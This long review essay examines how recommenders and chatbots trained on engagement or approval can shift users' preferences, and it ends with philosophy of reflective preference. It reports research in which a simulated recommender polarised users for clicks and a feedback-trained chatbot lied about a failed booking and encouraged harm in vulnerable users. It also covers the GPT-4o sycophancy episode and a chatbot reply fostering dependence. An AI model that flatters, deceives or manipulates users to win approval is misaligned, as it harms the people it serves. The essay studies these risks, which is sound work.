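Keeping a system short-sighted is harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that software can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at prediction or by making users easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users hidden when the training method does not lead the software to act on it, even though doing so would raise its score.

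They devised very simple tests of whether the incentive stays hidden. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But a learner trained to maximise only the current round should defect, and ordinary one-step learners almost always did.

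The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, though none of them was planning ahead. Those that happened to cooperate scored well because their earlier cooperation earned them points later, so the procedure copied them.

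A company's A/B tests could have a similar effect. If the winning version of a feed won partly because it changed its users, the company has selected for that change, even if every version optimises only for the next click. This selection is much weaker than in the experiment, because each test compares only a few versions, but it could add up over many tests.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. They assumed that seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users who like the top article come back more often. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Some of the apparent success therefore came from driving people away. Anyone who saw only the average click rate could mistake this for a change in taste.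 The researchers tried moving each learner to a different set of users before it could benefit from changing them. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied software that plans ahead. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose the actions that earn the most reward over a whole sequence, and here the reward is clicks. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The definition leaves out systems that change people only by accident.

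Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other post. The researchers assumed that seeing the other side's posts makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's, up to a 75% chance.

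For about the first quarter of the session, the trained recommender mostly tested left-wing users with left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked much more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and did not polarise the centrist, on whom the method didn't work. Showing a strongly left-wing user right-wing posts for a quarter of the session loses a little over two clicks, but raising the chance of a click from 40% to 75% for the second half would gain about five.

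A much simpler strategy earned similar rewards. It recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Tampering therefore earned little extra reward, but the software learned to tamper every time the researchers repeated the training. The simpler strategy's random posts would also have polarised some users by chance.

The simulation shows that software can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but not that one exists on a real platform, because the researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users. They based that effect on studies of people who saw opposing views on social media, but experiments on Facebook and on a copy of YouTube found that changing the political content people saw had little effect on their attitudes. Real users also have many more interests than the simulated users, which would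 make any such strategy harder to learn.

### Penalising preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that companies predict how a recommender will shift users' preferences before releasing it. A company would first train a model to estimate users' preferences, and how these change, from records of what users saw and chose. It would then run the new recommender on users simulated by the model and compare the resulting preferences with a baseline it considers safe.

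The researchers used two such baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed by seeing random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. They then trained a recommender to maximise:

score = E(current) + ν₁E(initial) + ν₂E(random)

Each E measures how much the user would value the chosen items under their current preferences, their initial preferences or the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count, and the experiments weighted all three terms equally. A recommender that turned jazz fans into pop fans would score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

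In the simulation, each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users valued an item more the closer its direction was to their own. Users started near 130 degrees and drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. They chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, especially around 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there, which is the incentive that Russell describes.

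| Preferences used to judge the items | One-step | Long-term | One-step with penalty | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-term planning produced the most engagement, but users would have got nothing from the same items if they had kept their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. With it, engagement was 30% lower than in the unpenalised long-term system and about 8% lower than in the one-step system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though few companies would describe a 30% loss that way.

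The penalised system's higher total is unsurprising, because it was trained to maximise that total. In a better test, designers have only a learned model of their users. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on 7,500 simulated sessions of ten choices each. Recommenders trained using this model scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

Random recommendations are a questionable baseline because a random sample from a platform full of outrage will also contain a lot of outrage. They also affect some users more than others. When random posts replaced personalised ones on the Indian video platform that Kalra studied, the effects were larger for users with more extreme preferences. Both baselines also penalise welcome changes, such as learning to enjoy opera. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm.

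### Whose preferences should count

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change. They imagine a user, Bob, who would initially rate a conspiracy video at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later video at +100. If we judge each of three videos by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Leaving him alone scores zero, so by this measure the best policy is to convert him. The total is −300 if we judge all three by his original preferences, and the mathematics doesn't determine which total to use.

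The paper compares eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that judge the system | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Permits any influence that wins people over |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Can stop people changing their minds |
| Natural shift | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
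| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | A set that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide what is correct |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every set the person could come to have | Any one of them can veto an action |

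Protecting initial preferences can harm users, though it seems the safest choice. It would protect Bob if he started out as a sceptic, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to doubt. Serving initial preferences can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

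Judging a system by a person's final preferences gives it even more freedom, because it can do anything that the person eventually approves of. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this objective.

The last objective in the table allows an action only if it would leave the person at least as well off as they would be without the system, whichever preferences they came to have. This objective could permit a good language tutor, since a student might approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. But Bob's two sets of preferences conflict over conspiracy videos, so the system may do nothing.

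These counterexamples show that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they don't show how often it would or prove that no better objective exists. Collecting more data would not remove the dilemma, though, because the analysis already assumes that designers know exactly how people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

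### Evidence from deployed systems

The evidence for planned preference change is mostly theoretical or comes from simulated users whose preferences researchers made easy to change. Recent experiments on real platforms show that feeds can have lasting effects, but not that a recommender changed people's tastes because the change was profitable. On X, for example, Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed had a lasting effect partly because people had followed new accounts, which they could do without their tastes changing.

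After the campaign of sleep reminders, Luo examined patterns such as which categories of video had gained space in people's feeds, to distinguish a change in the algorithm from simple persuasion or novelty. But the algorithm may have learned a taste that people already had. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that, in the experiment on Douyin, four weeks without personalisation did not change how polarised people's opinions were. This is slight evidence against large effects, but opinions are only one kind of preference, and four weeks may be too short to undo years of use.

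A decisive test would randomly assign users to two recommenders that have the same posts and the same measure of engagement but plan over different lengths of time. Before and after using them, everyone would choose from an identical menu outside the feed, so that researchers could separate changes in taste from changes in what the system offered. Both groups would then use the same feed for several weeks so that researchers could see whether any difference lasted. Researchers would also have to follow up the people who quit, because if jazz fans left, the remaining users could like jazz less on average even if nobody's taste had changed.

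If Russell is right, the long-horizon recommender should shift its users' tastes further towards content that earns more clicks, and that shift should explain part of their extra engagement. If tastes shifted equally in both groups, the feeds would be changing people, but not because of long-term planning. Researchers should also ask users whether they welcomed any change.

Netflix has already run experiments large enough to test whether recommendations change tastes. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), the company randomly boosted different categories of programme, such as films or unscripted shows, for five weeks in eight groups of about a million users each. The experiment by Aridor and colleagues measured the combined effect of many small improvements to the recommender. Neither experiment was designed to test for changes in taste, but a company could add a common menu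 and a follow-up period to either.

### Permissible change and manipulation

A test showing that a recommender had changed people's tastes wouldn't show that the change was wrong. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI changes preferences and which changes are acceptable. They count automatic likes and dislikes as preferences, along with considered ones. In their framework, people's surroundings, abilities and behaviour shape what they prefer. For example, people tend to like activities they find easy, and doing something often can create a liking for it.

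Franklin and colleagues add two kinds of preference that could help separate acceptable change from manipulation. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as a man's wish that he didn't enjoy gossip. A preference-change preference concerns how preferences form. The same man might be glad to lose his taste for gossip after thinking about the harm it does, but object if an app removed the taste without his knowledge. On this account, learning and deliberate efforts to change one's character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. Acceptable influence engages people's ability to reflect and serves their own interests and goals.

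A feed that teaches someone about opera at her request easily meets this standard, while the simulated recommender that showed left-wing users right-wing posts to polarise them clearly does not. Many real cases would be harder to judge because users can see each post but not the pattern across thousands of them, so they may not understand how their tastes formed.

A feed might also change people's meta-preferences. A user who has become a conspiracy theorist through the feed may approve of both their new beliefs and the way they acquired them. This approval is a problem for any system that aims to serve reflective preferences. Designers could ask people in advance which changes they would accept, but this would give their initial preferences authority over everything they later learned.

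The distinction is also difficult to write into law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objected that the draft Act covered AI that distorts people's behaviour but not AI that distorts their preferences. A system could therefore fall outside the law if it changed what people want without immediately changing what they do. The paper proposed banning AI systems that "purposefully and materially" manipulate preferences. Depending on how courts read "purposefully", the ban might not cover the case that worries Russell, in which nobody intends to change users and the software changes them only because doing so earns more clicks.

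## Chatbots trained on user approval

Unlike a feed, which selects from what people have already made, a chatbot writes its own answers, so training can change what it tells each person. Developers train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers, and people often judge an answer before they have acted on it. A man who asks whether he was right to walk out of his sister's wedding may enjoy hearing that he was, but wish a week later that someone had told him to apologise. Critics worry that rewarding the first reaction produces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests.

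### From a thumbs-up to a reward

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the model on examples of good answers, and afterwards uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

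Users' reactions can become a reward in several ways. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks one answer as good or bad. A choice between two answers to the same prompt shows which is better, and companies usually pay annotators to make these comparisons. A return visit is a reaction to a whole conversation, so a company could reward the model for whatever it wrote before the user came back.

The company also decides how much each signal counts, much as X sets weights for likes and replies. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to send an angry email to their boss. In this invented example, the main score stands for everything except the user's reaction:

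| Answer | Main score | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait until tomorrow" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "Send it, you deserve better" | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If a thumbs-up has a weight of 0.2, the cautious answer scores 0.90 and the flattering answer scores 0.78. If the weight is 1, the cautious answer scores 1.3 and the flattering answer scores 1.5. The flattering answer scores higher at any weight above 0.5, although the quality of both answers stays the same.

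A feed's ranking system can only promote quarrels that someone has written, whereas a chatbot can itself write whatever earns approval. Users also tell chatbots about their troubles and beliefs, so a model trained on their approval can learn different tricks for different people. Training on paid annotators' ratings can teach it only tricks that work on annotators in general, because the model usually has little information about each annotator.

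### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn such tricks. The researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small for a chatbot. It talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied their ratings. The researchers trained it to give more answers like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, then repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

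They tried this in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Hiding the fact that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
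| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy, where many people would appreciate hearing an unwelcome truth. So the researchers made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while giving the others good advice.

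A model that had to treat everyone alike would have lost far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. But the users' backgrounds showed which group they were in, so the model could please both. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good advice.

Two remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, but harmful behaviour fell only a little. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot stopped lying and instead discouraged people from travelling, which the second model often failed to flag as harmful. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after training on user approval. Adding the safety examples improved the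 test scores even where the model remained harmful.

As in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the researchers built the weakness into the users. Vulnerable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, though the results held without this hint. Williams and colleagues also call the setting with risky acts unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step always enjoyed it. The experiment shows that a chatbot trained on approval can learn to find and exploit people who reward harm, but it did not measure how many real people do so or how often. It also provides little evidence about long-term planning. The researchers tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and harm did not increase much.

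Model size does not seem to explain the result, since Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, which used real people and found that training on human ratings taught models to convince raters that wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the chatbot's main models. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

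Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly" off, but nobody flagged sycophancy, and the release checks included no test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the new model on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

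User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor way to catch a fault caused by seeking approval, because the fault improves the test result. However, the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

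OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That could bring training closer to reflective preferences, since people can judge advice better once they have followed it. It could also reward an induced preference shift, if a chatbot can make users easier to satisfy over time.

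Many of the later changes concern people in crisis. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, report that in August 2025 OpenAI described changes to make ChatGPT more empathic, refer people to services such as crisis lines, and pass some conversations to human reviewers when a user might physically harm someone. Anthropic added mental health restrictions to its chatbot, Claude. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced it would end open-ended roleplay for people under 18. These measures limit what chatbots do in dangerous conversations, but they don't show whether developers still reward them for pleasing people in ordinary ones.

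### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). They gave the chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time.

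Across all their material, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. These rates leave out replies that neither approved nor disapproved. For everyday requests for advice, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 questions. Users' ratings may not explain all of the sycophancy. Williams and colleagues note that researchers are unsure how much of it comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text that models first learn from.

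The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how the people who received approval differed from the others, on scales from 1 to 7:

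| Outcome | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference either, though they trusted the reply less. A developer would therefore have to change what the chatbot approves of, because making it sound less gushing would probably not be enough.

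The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Nobody independent judged the conflicts in the third experiment, so some people who became more confident may have been right. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and a stated intention to return after one session, which is much weaker than the dependence clinicians study.

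The last two rows of the table matter most for training, because a developer who selected models by ratings or expected return visits would choose the one that left people less willing to apologise. Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that many valued an impartial opinion and thought they had received one, so their high ratings may not have reflected what they wanted from the advice.

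### Loneliness and heavy use

Chatbots could also affect people through months of ordinary conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

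In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the chatbot may have made people lonelier or lonely people may have used it more. The groups differed in how they talked to the chatbot, but none used a model trained without user approval as a target, so the trial gives no direct evidence about the effect of that target.

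OpenAI also studied how people use ChatGPT outside a trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. In a survey of 4,076 users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice feature. An average across all users could easily miss harm to the few who are most attached, as it could in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

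Companion chatbots can also make people feel better for a while. In an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session over a week, and on most days they felt less lonely than a control group. The control group's loneliness also fell during the week, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. This relief is compatible with the link between heavy use and worse outcomes, because someone may feel better after every conversation and still see less of their friends, and a rating at the end of each conversation would record only the relief.

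People also keep using chatbots for reasons other than flattery. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, and 74 considered themselves dependent on chatbots. Those who felt more dependent were more likely to say that a chatbot's support for their thoughts and feelings influenced their use (a correlation of 0.35). But participants mostly described dependence as constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, which a blunt but useful chatbot could also encourage.

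The users who described themselves as dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. Anderson and Wood found a similar mismatch among Instagram users and concluded that people overestimate their addiction, but Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't capture what dependence on a chatbot is like. The mismatch is consistent with both explanations, so neither self-descriptions nor the scales can show how common dependence is.

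### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of them came from a support group. The logs held 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing in faster-than-light travel or thinking the chatbot was conscious. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 78% of a sample.

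More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were labelled sycophantic. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot presented itself as conscious. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages.

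These are correlations. A person absorbed in a romance with a chatbot will probably declare love and also stay longer, so the declaration may not be the reason they stay. The logs also come from people who were harmed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such conversations happen or how many end well. But if romantic replies do prolong conversations, a developer that rewarded length would be training its chatbot to write them, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

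A chatbot can also treat a person differently over time without further training. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, which could remember their earlier sessions. When they were distressed, it asked fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. When the distress came from within, such as self-doubt, it also became more likely to set limits or suggest outside help than to challenge what they said. A test of only a first conversation would miss these changes.

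### How newer chatbots respond to attachment

The benchmark *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots behave in longer conversations under pressure. A language model played four people, among them a student and a recently widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request and then, over up to 12 exchanges, treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In a control version, the person did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations across eight chatbots that were free to the public in April 2026.

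Two other language models scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. A score of 1 was neutral. These are the averages from the main judge:

| Chatbot | Developer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.80 |
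| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 0.82 |
| Grok (older fast version) | xAI | 0.99 |

All the averages are below 1, partly because they include the control conversations. Under combined pressure, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. One Grok reply that received the highest score for encouraging dependence was: "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

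The main judge was an older Claude model that had also played the users, which might have favoured Anthropic. But the second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, put the chatbots in almost the same order. The highest average was seven times the lowest in the main judge's scores, but only 2.4 times in the second judge's. Six chatbots encouraged attachment significantly more under combined pressure than in the control version according to the main judge's scores, and four according to the second judge's.

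Models from the same developer scored alike regardless of size, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the training after the initial text-prediction stage explains the differences. If they are right, developers can address the problem. However, the benchmark doesn't show which part of that training matters. A chatbot could encourage attachment because users rewarded it, because its developer wanted a warm personality, or because it was continuing a romantic story the way such stories usually go. Developers have also released newer models since April.

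### Approval and retention

Training a chatbot for approval and training it for retention can reward different behaviour. Someone who asks how many grams are in a cup of flour gets the answer, presses thumbs-up and leaves. Training on approval would reward that answer, while training on conversation length would favour a reply that led to a chat about baking. When a user says goodnight, a plea to stay might annoy them and still keep them talking. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companion apps use emotional manipulation when people try to leave.

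OpenAI has described training models for approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It has not described rewarding a model for return visits or time spent, and Moore and colleagues note that chatbot developers often deny optimising for time. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure usage patterns, along with ratings and side-by-side preferences. A company that keeps the version people use more is selecting for retention, the kind of hidden incentive Krueger and colleagues studied.

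The clearest example of training for engagement comes from Chai, a company that makes a companion app. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by its researchers, Irvine and colleagues, as a documented case of retraining a chatbot on real users' reactions. But Chu and colleagues say that chatbot platforms rarely disclose what they reward, and that outsiders can't recover a training target from conversations. Their method estimates only which rewards would best explain a chatbot's behaviour. They found, for example, that the companion app Replika consistently asks distressed users questions, which could be a sign of training for longer conversations or of an attempt at good listening.

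A company can also try to keep users in ways that don't involve the model. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared". Changing what the chatbot learns from would not remove that message.

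## What reflective preferences are and whether a system should serve them

Ruth watches celebrity gossip on her phone for an hour most evenings and says she wants to learn Spanish. A recommender trained on her behaviour will show her more gossip. Critics would prefer it to serve her reflective preferences, but philosophers and economists disagree about what those are. Four of their accounts imply different feeds for Ruth, even if the company knew everything about her.

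### Four accounts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch gossip, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Not every second-order desire should direct a feed. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt reserved the term "second-order volition" for cases in which someone wants a desire to move them to act. Ruth has one if she wants her interest in Spanish to determine what she watches when she picks up her phone. If she also disowns her taste for gossip, the recommender should replace gossip with Spanish. But if she is happy to be a gossip fan, as Frankfurt's "willing addict" is happy to be an addict, it should keep the gossip in her feed.

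In economists' two-self models, the reflective self acts as a planner, who doesn't have to reject momentary desires. As a planner, Ruth might want twenty minutes of gossip, twenty minutes of Spanish and then sleep. The recommender should offer that mix and make it easy for her to stop. If an evening class would teach her more than any video, the recommender should help her close the app.

Extrapolated volition, the target Vendrov and Nixon proposed, is what Ruth would want if she had more information and more time to deliberate. It may differ from anything she would say she wants today. Suppose that after a year of watching ten minutes of Spanish videos a day, she still couldn't hold a conversation, and that she would give up on Spanish now if she knew this. Under this target, the recommender should drop the lessons she asked for.

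More information can also remove a goal for the wrong reason. Thoma (2020) points out in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that a person who already had all publicly available information might no longer want to read or learn. A fully informed Ruth would know Spanish grammar and have no use for lessons, but that is no reason to withhold them from the real Ruth. Thoma suggests starting from a person's current fundamental aims and letting ideal reasoning correct only how they pursue them.

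The philosopher Agnes Callard studies aspiration, in which someone tries to acquire a value they do not yet fully hold. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, she explained that the new value must matter for its own sake, so learning Spanish to get a pay rise would not count. Ruth is an aspirant if she finds Spanish poetry dull but wants to learn to love it. According to Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), such a person knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Her current ratings are therefore a poor guide, and the recommender should keep showing her poems a little harder than she enjoys, even when she rates them badly.

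| Account | What the company needs to know | What the feed should do |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order desires | Which desire Ruth wants to act on | Replace gossip only if she disowns it |
| Planner | What each activity is worth to her, in the app and outside it | Offer a mix and help her stop |
| Extrapolated volition | What she would want if she knew and thought more | Drop Spanish if she would |
| Aspiration | What she is trying to learn to value | Show harder Spanish than she now enjoys |

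Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, explicitly rejects Frankfurt's framework for people like this. An aspirant neither identifies with the new outlook nor feels alienated from it, so Ruth may be unable to say which desire is truly hers. Callard gives authority to the future self the aspirant is trying to become, but in practice nobody can ask the future Ruth anything. If she abandons poetry after a month, she may have failed, or she may have learned that it isn't for her. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits but have no desire to engage in them. Many learners enjoy Spanish from the first lesson, and for them enjoyment is a reasonable guide.

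The usual definition of a reflective preference combines parts of all these accounts without resolving their conflicts. A company could begin where the accounts mostly agree, for example with a lesson Ruth has asked for, has time for and would still want if she were better informed.

### Authenticity

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses Frankfurt's account to ask whether feeds keep people from being their authentic selves. Brown says authenticity has at least two parts: acting on desires one endorses and understanding what those desires are.

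Brown thinks current feeds do badly on the first, because someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may enjoy it, hate it or have looked away to talk to their spouse. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires by design, but the example doesn't show that much. If Ruth were content with her gossip, a feed trained on watch time would suit her by luck.

Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. A feed that supplied only what she requested might never have prompted the thought, so giving people more control can prevent such discoveries. Brown suggests that feeds should show people the pattern the software has found and let them say whether they want more of it. If Ruth finishes every interview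 with a Mexican actor, for example, those interviews might be a better way for her to learn Spanish than the grammar lessons she requested.

### Whether there is a coherent self to serve

All this assumes that Ruth has considered preferences for a system to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise a similar assumption in economics. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

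In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The two values are hard to reconcile, and nothing shows which is correct. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. Ruth might likewise ask for Spanish at breakfast and gossip at bedtime, and we would need a further argument to show that the breakfast answer comes from her real self.

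Infante and colleagues also imagine a man, Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He now knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is more prominent without making a mistake. This is a problem for extrapolated volition, because people might never be able to decide how much gossip is worth a Spanish lesson, however long they thought about it.

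However, a system can serve some considered preferences without assuming that people have a complete set. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing. They also accept that a two-part model may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. People who set limits on their phone use, and give up money to keep them, are more like these drug users than like Joe.

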